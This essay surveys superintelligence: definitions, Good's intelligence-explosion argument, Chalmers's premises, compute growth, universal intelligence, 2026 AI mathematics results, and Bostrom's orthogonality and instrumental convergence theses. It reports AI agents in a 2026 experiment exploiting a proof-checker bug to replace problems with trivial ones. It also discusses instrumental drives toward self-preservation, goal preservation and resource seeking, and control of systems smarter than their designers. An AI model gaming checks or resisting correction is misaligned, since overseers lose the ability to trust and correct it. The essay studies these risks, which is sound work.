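# Superintelligence and Human Direction: Would Machines Surpass Us, and Would the Outcome Be Ours to Choose?

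## What is superintelligence, and what would it mean for people to direct its arrival?

A superintelligence is a system that thinks far better than the best human minds in almost every field. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". No such system is known to exist. In principle an enhanced human brain or a very well organised group of people could also qualify, but writers now nearly always mean a machine, which they call artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

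Breadth matters in this definition because computers have beaten people at single tasks, from arithmetic to chess, for decades. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) made that point in a sceptical lecture at Gresham College. He noted that Bostrom concedes that a looser, preliminary version of the definition is vague, and complained that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without analysing its methods in detail.

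Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the machine must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares the machine with large organisations of people instead of individuals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) mean systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine that greatly outclassed every individual person in nearly every field would meet Bostrom's definition but could still fall short of the other three. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is close may therefore be thinking of different machines.

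None of these definitions requires consciousness. Chalmers proposes measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. It is harder to decide whether a definition should mention goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes in its definition of ASI the potential to set its own goals. People disagree about whether a very capable machine would have aims that nobody gave it, and adopting that definition would mean assuming an answer, so Bostrom's narrower definition is a safer starting point.

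Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an earlier milestone than superintelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, though people may still do part of the work. An intelligence explosion is a period in which that loop makes capabilities grow faster and faster. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Researchers compare existing systems using a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one (the ECI), and the AI company Anthropic keeps an internal one (the AECI).

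### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument from which Chalmers and many others begin. The argument is only a few sentences long and runs as follows.

1. A machine counts as ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
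3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need to make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers supplies the reasoning that Good left out between the third step and the fourth. If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it is also a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

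Good's conclusion is about what would happen, but even in this form the argument shows only what each machine could do. To reach that conclusion, Chalmers adds the condition that every machine in turn does what it is capable of doing. The five steps also don't specify the generation time, which is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes, and they allow the gains to shrink from one generation to the next. An unbroken sequence of ever better machines could therefore take weeks or centuries.

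Researchers now tend to place the start of the loop earlier than Good did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It argues that the loop can begin before any machine surpasses everyone at everything, because systems that are good at AI research could be enough. Older texts often call the intelligence explosion "the singularity". Writers have used that word for anything from rapid, unpredictable change to growth that runs to infinity, but Chalmers uses it only for an explosion by Good's mechanism.

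Chalmers ends his quotation of Good's passage just before the proviso about docility, although he devotes much of his own paper to the problem it raises. The proviso is strange because Good hoped to learn the method of control from the machine, but a machine will give honest advice about its own control only if it is already docile. Its designers would have to make it that docile beforehand, without its help.

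Good supported the project. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), discusses more fully what people might do about it. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science then advances far faster than ever before. Good thought such machines could give useful political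 and economic advice if people had "properly 'motivated'" them. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. Eventually, he wanted there to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed the date would be 1978.

### Four meanings of human direction

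Good's remarks about motivation and about the United Nations concern different questions. Human direction means the influence people actually have, which can be over whether anyone builds superintelligence, how fast it arrives, what goals it has, and who makes decisions afterwards.

The most basic of these is whether anyone builds it. Chalmers's argument allows for a refusal, since he claims only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a general disinclination to continue, or active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He thinks motivational defeaters, which include human decisions to stop, are the most likely kind, but he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

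People might also accept superintelligence as a goal but disagree about how fast to reach it. Pacing is the deliberate limiting of how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Speed matters even to someone who is confident that the AI systems will be safe, because AI would speed up some activities more than others. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to each recipient. A slower transition would leave more time for such work.

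Directing the arrival of superintelligence also involves shaping its goals, which is the concern of alignment research. Muehlhauser and Salamon distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one and look for ways to make the controlled kind more likely. Chalmers considers limiting what a system can do, for example by building a machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own, but he expects this to be unstable in the long run. He puts more weight on the values that people build into early systems.

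Even if a machine had well-chosen goals, the question of who makes decisions afterwards would remain open. A machine that faithfully served a single government would count as aligned with its users, but everyone else might have no say. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The question of who decides also includes whether people or machines do. A handover is a transfer of authority over society's main decisions from people to AI systems. It can be planned, or it can happen gradually as people defer a little more each year to a system's advice.

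Someone can believe that people cannot choose whether superintelligence arrives but can still influence how it turns out. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He held that competition would bring about superhuman intelligence even if every government feared it. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators", with the "freedom to establish initial conditions", and so could bring about a less hostile outcome. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that people might not know beforehand which nudge was right.

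The claim that superintelligence is inevitable implies nothing by itself about its goals or its owners. But the four matters do affect one another. A lasting decision not to build it would make the other three moot, and a very fast transition would leave little time to get the goals right or to agree on who should hold authority.

### Three disputed assumptions

The value of human direction depends on three assumptions that people often make together: that machines can far exceed us, that the transition would be fast, and that early human choices would last. A person can accept any one and reject the others.

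In the 1962 essay, Good allowed that there might be a ceiling that keeps machines from far exceeding us. Below it, machines would retrieve information superbly, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Sixty years later, Genewein and colleagues still list a plateau near human level as one possible future, alongside systems that exceed what human collectives can do. If AI plateaus, it may still change a great deal, but the problem of controlling something far cleverer than its controllers would not arise in the form Good described.

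Good's argument does not establish how quickly the transition would happen, so the assumption that it would be fast needs separate support. Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion possible on preliminary evidence, but they name frictions that could slow or prevent it: additional research effort may yield less, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs take months. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the change would take months or come as slow shifts over decades. In a slow transition, people can watch each generation of systems and correct mistakes, whereas the outcome of a fast one depends far more on the rules, habits and designs already in place when it begins.

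Vinge's talk of initial conditions assumes that early human choices would last, as does any plan to give the first systems good values and leave the rest to them. Chalmers suggests how values could last. If people build systems that value scientific progress, those systems will naturally build successors that value it too, and so on, though he says only that values "may well" carry over in this way. Good was less sure what later machines would be like. He wrote that machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He meant engineering principles, but the same doubt applies to values, since the original intention could be lost in any of many redesigns.

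Lock-in is a state in which some values or rulers become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. Careful work on the first systems achieves little unless early choices last, but if they do, any mistakes in them will last too, and the people who made the choices will have made them for everyone who comes later.

### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 companies were treating superintelligence as a near prospect. Genewein and colleagues call human-level AGI a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, and discuss at length what might follow it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence. Meta set up a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs a year later. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity was already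 under way. People in the industry were also publicly arguing for more control over the development of superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which asks policymakers to develop ways to "steer and constrain an intelligence explosion". Others went further, and in October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

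## Could machines surpass human minds, and by how much?

Good took it for granted that people could build a machine cleverer than themselves, and asked what would follow. Chalmers argues for the starting point as well. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is a superintelligence by his mouse comparison. His argument has three premises:

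1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Together the premises imply that there will be superintelligence. Each has the proviso "absent defeaters", so a war or a decision to stop developing AI would not refute it. The published paper defines all three of Chalmers's terms, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument, complained in a piece for the technology think tank IEET that he would not define them.

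### Which premise carries the weight

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that if the brain is a machine, and people can eventually simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they can eventually simulate a brain, and the simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same much faster. An opponent could reply that thought depends on processes no artificial system can reproduce, or that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers sees little evidence that the brain relies on such processes, but he does not regard the matter as settled. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

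The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, since parents do not have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and it has turned out to be the method that matters. Genewein and colleagues describe how developers have spent a decade raising performance by training larger models on more data, and have since added further stages of training. The extension premise therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Anyone who rejects it would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near the maximum,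 or exactly at the limit of what people can build.

The amplification premise matters most, because it takes the argument from "somewhat better than us" to "far beyond us". It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, after 49 generations the machines are a hundred times as intelligent as their first designers. If the gains halve each time instead, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, the machines still surpass people but never by more than about 21 per cent, which is too little to make them superintelligent.

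Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural problem for his argument. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who could produce a computer when an average person would have produced nothing of importance. This example is weak support, because Turing built on the work of many other people. Thorstad disputes the thesis at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

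Chalmers's list of defeaters also includes shortages of resources and reluctance among the machines themselves. An AI+ system might conclude that building a successor is against its interests, or might stop others from building one. Prinz (2013) considers the most serious problem for the argument to be that human life may end long before any of this happens. That would prevent superintelligence, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is impossible.

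### A route through numbers

Genewein and colleagues describe a route to superintelligence that does not depend on the proportionality thesis. To count as ASI by their standard, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must do so in about a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit is meant to prevent the experts from building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. A system that matched but did not exceed human experts in every field would fall between AGI and ASI.

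Machines could get much of the way to this bar through the quantity of their work alone. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of work. Thirty thousand copies of an expert-level system, each running at ten times human speed, would put in the same amount in one year. No copy would need to be smarter than a human expert, provided the copies worked together as well as people do.

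Digital systems lend themselves to this because their operators have the complete code and can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages over biological minds, all of which grow with computing power:

- Information goes in and out faster. Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing can run faster, or along more lines at once.
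- Working memory can be far larger, and the system can memorise far more.
- A system can move to better hardware.
- Operators can copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or multiply the copies.
- Copies can share experience directly, including the raw signals from which a network learns.

They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's counterargument that communicating slowly forces people to form deep models of the world and of each other. A machine with fast connections may not need such models and may never form them.

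### What ten billion times more computing would buy

Effective compute is the amount of computing power available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Each year, the same money buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in computing hardware grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Anyone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of people on Earth.

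The investment trend is the hardest to sustain. Growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years would raise annual spending to about 9,500 times its present level, more than today's world economy could pay for. But better hardware and algorithms alone would make a fixed AI workload at least 4 times cheaper each year, by the same authors' estimate. At that rate, it would be about a million times cheaper in a decade, and a job that now takes a billion dollars' worth of computing would cost just under a thousand dollars. Almost anyone could then use abilities that only the richest companies can afford today.

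None of this determines how fast ability will grow. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a level of ability that some system has already reached, so we can infer little from it about levels that none has reached. Ten billion times as much effective compute would add only ten steps on some scale of ability if each tenfold increase adds one fixed step, but would multiply ability ten billion times if ability rises in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results that relate performance to computing power, data and model size, have predicted performance well over a limited range, but some have broken down. Raw search is also a poor use of extra computing power. Even in chess, programs became strong by getting better at choosing which lines to examine,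 because no computer could examine every line.

### Four pathways and their frictions

Genewein and colleagues see four technological pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel and reinforce one another.

| Pathway | How it might work | What could slow it | What could offset this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, more computing power | High-quality text may run out this decade; money, chips and energy may not keep up; neural networks may reach a ceiling | Data from simulations and from improved AI output; more efficient hardware and algorithms |
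| New paradigms | New architectures or ways of learning | Ideas get harder to find; a new method may prove itself only at great expense | AI help with research |
| Collectives | Many AGI-level agents divide up work and specialise | Every agent needs computing power and energy; coordination takes effort | Fast communication, which reduces the need for layers of management |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the code, training data or division of labour of later AI | Experiments and chip manufacture take time; reliable feedback may run out | Better choice of experiments; AI help with evaluation |

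Of the four pathways, only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from. The collectives pathway doesn't need smarter individual agents, but nobody yet knows which tasks a large group of similar agents can do much better than one. Today's groups often gain from working in parallel, and less from specialising. A deliberate slowdown after an accident or a public backlash could affect all four pathways.

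The growing difficulty of research shows how hard these frictions are to weigh. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI systems could do the work, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, or about two years if spending on hardware stayed constant. But they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

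### A scale for every possible mind

To say how far a machine exceeds people, one needs a scale that does not stop at people. Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and both later became co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, which borrows it as a loose guide. After comparing many definitions from psychology, they concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns that into a number:

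$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
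- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

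In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head does as well as possible if the coins are fair. A more intelligent agent would also do well with biased coins, because it would notice the bias and change its guess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that learns which actions tend to bring rewards would score higher.

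The agent with the highest possible score is a mathematical ideal called AIXI. It treats every environment in $E$ as a possible description of its situation, uses the weights in the formula as initial probabilities, and revises them as observations arrive. At each step it considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because computing $K$ means finding the shortest program that describes something. That would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and what they produce, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Even if $K$ were computable, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation.

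Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach it in the limit, and warn that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a person would score. They suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. The formula therefore gives a clear meaning to a mind surpassing ours, but we cannot use it to work out how far above ours a mind could be.

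### Objections

Many psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Legg and Hutter review theories that divide it into seven abilities or more than a hundred, and Charles Spearman's theory that one general factor underlies them all. Even if Spearman was right about people, abilities that are correlated in humans might not be correlated in machines.

Chalmers answers by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also requires other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to improve along with it. The reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion less certain, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, and Chalmers admits that how many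 abilities would improve together is an open question. He expects the self-amplifying ability to be more closely linked to calculation than to wisdom.

A related objection is that skill is always relative to an environment. An animal that thrives in a forest may be helpless in a city, and it seems arbitrary to average over every world a computer could describe. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decision making in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is a good reason not to treat the formula as the true measure of intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that machines could surpass people, because that comparison can be limited to tasks people care about, as Genewein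 and colleagues' definition of ASI already is.

Some problems also can't be solved much faster by thinking more. A drug trial has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond, and nobody can simulate an economy or the weather precisely for long. Other problems have exact solutions that would take any computer far too long to find. Genewein and colleagues accept these limits, along with those set by physics and logic, such as the speed of light and Gödel's proof that no formal system can prove every mathematical truth. An ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but it could still be far better than people, because an approximate solution is often good enough. Chess programs beat every human, even though no machine will ever play provably perfect chess. We can't tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate, and Genewein and colleagues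 say that nobody can yet predict such things.

### The record in late 2026

Machines surpassed people at board games years ago. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that chess and Go matches between people and machines have become pointless because the machines always win. Research mathematics is a harder test because the answers are not known in advance, and machines improved at it greatly within one year.

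In November 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reported that the model had merely found overlooked solutions on the internet. Ten days later Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved another Erdős problem in six hours. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which he considered about as hard as a competition question.

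Much larger claims came in October 2026. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, and hundreds of research papers rely on it. The technology site Enter.co, in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, reported that the model found its proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic said that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną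 hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

These were not controlled tests, since the companies decided what to publish and when, and three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker result than the written paper, though Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs at the end of October. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, were organising a review with Ryan Williams, a specialist who had long doubted it. Two mechanically checked proofs are much better evidence than a company's word, but specialists still need to confirm that the formal statements mean what the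 companies claim.

If the result stands, an AI system has answered a question that specialists had left open for more than 25 years. The result would also weaken one version of the objection about hard problems, because the hypothesis was a standard assumption about which problems can't be made much easier, however clever the solver. The new method would still be slow, and Geekweek reported that it has little practical use for now because of its hardware demands.

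Impagliazzo and Paturi disagree about what the result means for human researchers. In The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected AI to do most of the solving while people verify and explain, a role he thought they would keep only "until next year". Paturi thought people would still be able to decide where research should go.

Genewein and colleagues mention two further examples from software. One is the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The other is a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. These examples show speed and scale, but neither was a controlled comparison with a human team.

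Standard tests are becoming less useful for measuring the gap between machines and people. Genewein and colleagues report that scores are quickly approaching the maximum on GPQA (expert-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming tasks) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). Once the best systems solve nearly everything on a test, it can no longer measure how far ahead of people they are. Systems can also score well by cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

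AI systems still fall short of people in several ways. They generally do not keep learning from experience after training, and they struggle with very long tasks and with plans that must adapt to unexpected events. They also state falsehoods confidently, and hostile instructions hidden in a text can mislead them. Genewein and colleagues say that most of these weaknesses have eased with each generation of models, but that it is unclear whether the trend will continue.

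AI systems may have a deeper shortfall in forming new concepts. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field, and transforming the field itself. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two, and discuss a possible "abstraction barrier" that would keep systems trained on human writing within human concepts. They doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could work its way to general relativity. No person did that alone either; it took a whole civilisation more than two centuries. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a fairer test, giving an AI system what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. He thought that the systems of 2025 would clearly fail.

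## Would such machines think and want as people do?

A machine could outperform people at every task without otherwise resembling them. Minds can be alike in their internal workings, their behaviour or their goals, and they can be alike in one of these ways without the others. An analogue clock and a digital clock show the same time using different mechanisms. Two people have nearly the same brain structure but may want opposite things.

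People could more easily inspect a machine whose workings resembled their own and predict one that behaved as they do, which would help them direct it. Similar goals would affect the outcome most, but they would not guarantee a good one, since some people want to dominate others.

### A large space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed mapping a vast range of minds, from animals to AI, by their skills and the software-like designs behind them. He rejected the idea of a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, as quoted in *The Book of Minds* (Ball, 2022). The AI researcher Murray Shanahan includes extraterrestrial minds in the space of possible minds, along with minds that could have evolved but never did. In a later text, Sloman added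 that no single architecture is the right one, because different designs suit different requirements, and that the space probably has sharp breaks.

None of this shows where AI will fall in the space of possible minds. Even if that space is enormous, the methods companies use may reach only a small region close to human minds.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that an artificial mind's goals could be very unlike a person's. He describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom develops this argument into two theses.

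The *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any final goal" could in principle be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

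This claim is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that strange goals are likely, or that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom points out in a footnote that it also does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. He allows some exceptions to the claim. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

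Bostrom's claim about likelihood is separate from his thesis. He thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. This claim has held up less well than the thesis. Training on human text now produces systems that discuss human values fluently, though that does not show they have those values, and it is not obvious how developers would train a system that cared only about pi.

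The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning the preservation of its present final goals, because an agent with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones.
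- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it achieves more with the same inputs.
- Resources, because almost any project can use matter, energy and computing power.

Even a modest goal could lead a machine to seek more resources. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources forever to check that it had made 32 and that each met the specification, if the extra checks didn't interfere with any of its goals.

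Bostrom qualifies this thesis too. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible. It might not need more intelligence if it had reliable advisers, and it might have no reason to expand if rivals had already taken all the resources. He avoids calling these goals "drives" because people can do things without a drive to do them, such as filing tax returns. The argument also starts from an agent with goals that extend into the future, and a system that only answers questions may have no such goals.

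Together, the theses describe a machine whose final goals are alien to people but which shares some of their intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. A machine that cared only about pi could therefore end up competing with people.

Neither thesis explains how developers who want a helpful machine would end up with a harmful one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this would happen because developers grow AI systems rather than designing them as engineers design a bridge. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, but they do not choose what each number does and mostly cannot interpret them. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but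 left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners.

They hold that current methods would very probably produce goals that people don't want, which is a much stronger claim than orthogonality. To support it, they need evidence about what training does, because showing that alien minds are possible is not enough.

### Reasons to expect likeness

The most direct way to make a human-like machine would be to copy a human. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Bostrom suggests that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person scanned, and might keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. But he warns that copying the brain, or later running and enhancing the emulation, could easily corrupt those motives.

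A faithful emulation would start with all three kinds of likeness. But copying alone adds no intelligence, as Chalmers noted, and the changes needed to make an emulation superintelligent could reduce the likeness. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading companies are pursuing machine learning instead. Emulation is therefore a reason to think that a human-like superintelligence may be possible, but not that one is likely.

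Language models have a weaker link to people. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Representing what a person believes, feels and wants helps a model predict what that person will write. Training therefore favours human-like behaviour, and perhaps some human-like internal processes. But it doesn't have to give the model human goals, just as a detective can predict what a thief will do without wanting to steal.

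Systems might also come to resemble one another because they all model the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as neural networks improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one network learned from images and another from text. If so, brains and machines could form similar pictures of the world despite starting out very different, though they could still have different goals.

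The human-like goals that people notice in chatbots may come from the character that a chatbot plays. Before its final stages of training, a language model can continue a text in almost any voice. Developers then train it to answer as one character, usually called the Assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that support this picture. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the Assistant with mechanisms similar to those they use for human and fictional character types. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same internal patterns encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, to someone in a story or to the Assistant.

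If this view is right, developers can choose a decent character from the many human ones available. But the same model can also play a demon or a cynic, so the Assistant's good intentions may be less fixed than a person's.

### Would enough intelligence find the right values?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are objectively true. A realist could argue that a superintelligence would discover these truths, as it would discover truths of mathematics, and would then act on them. If that were so, people would not need to choose its goals well, because it would correct them. The argument needs four premises:

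1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that fully understood them would have some motive to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh the agent's other goals.

Bostrom can accept the first premise and still resist the conclusion. He challenges the second by suggesting that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack some further faculty that moral understanding requires. He challenges the third by citing David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. A machine could know that cruelty is wrong, in the sense of answering every question about it correctly, and still have no motive to avoid it. Even if Hume is wrong, Bostrom can reject the fourth premise, because a strong enough standing desire could override any motive that came from moral knowledge.

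Bostrom illustrates the gap between intelligence and reasonableness with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life to suit his strange preference.

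A moral realist can fairly reply that if intelligence means only skill at achieving goals, it is hardly surprising that it doesn't determine which goals an agent has. But a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people in virtually all domains, and understanding ethics may be one of them. If understanding moral truths motivated every agent strongly enough, many of the combinations of high intelligence and bad goals that Bostrom describes could not exist. The remaining agents would be superintelligent about everything except morality, which seems possible, but they are a smaller group than his thesis suggests.

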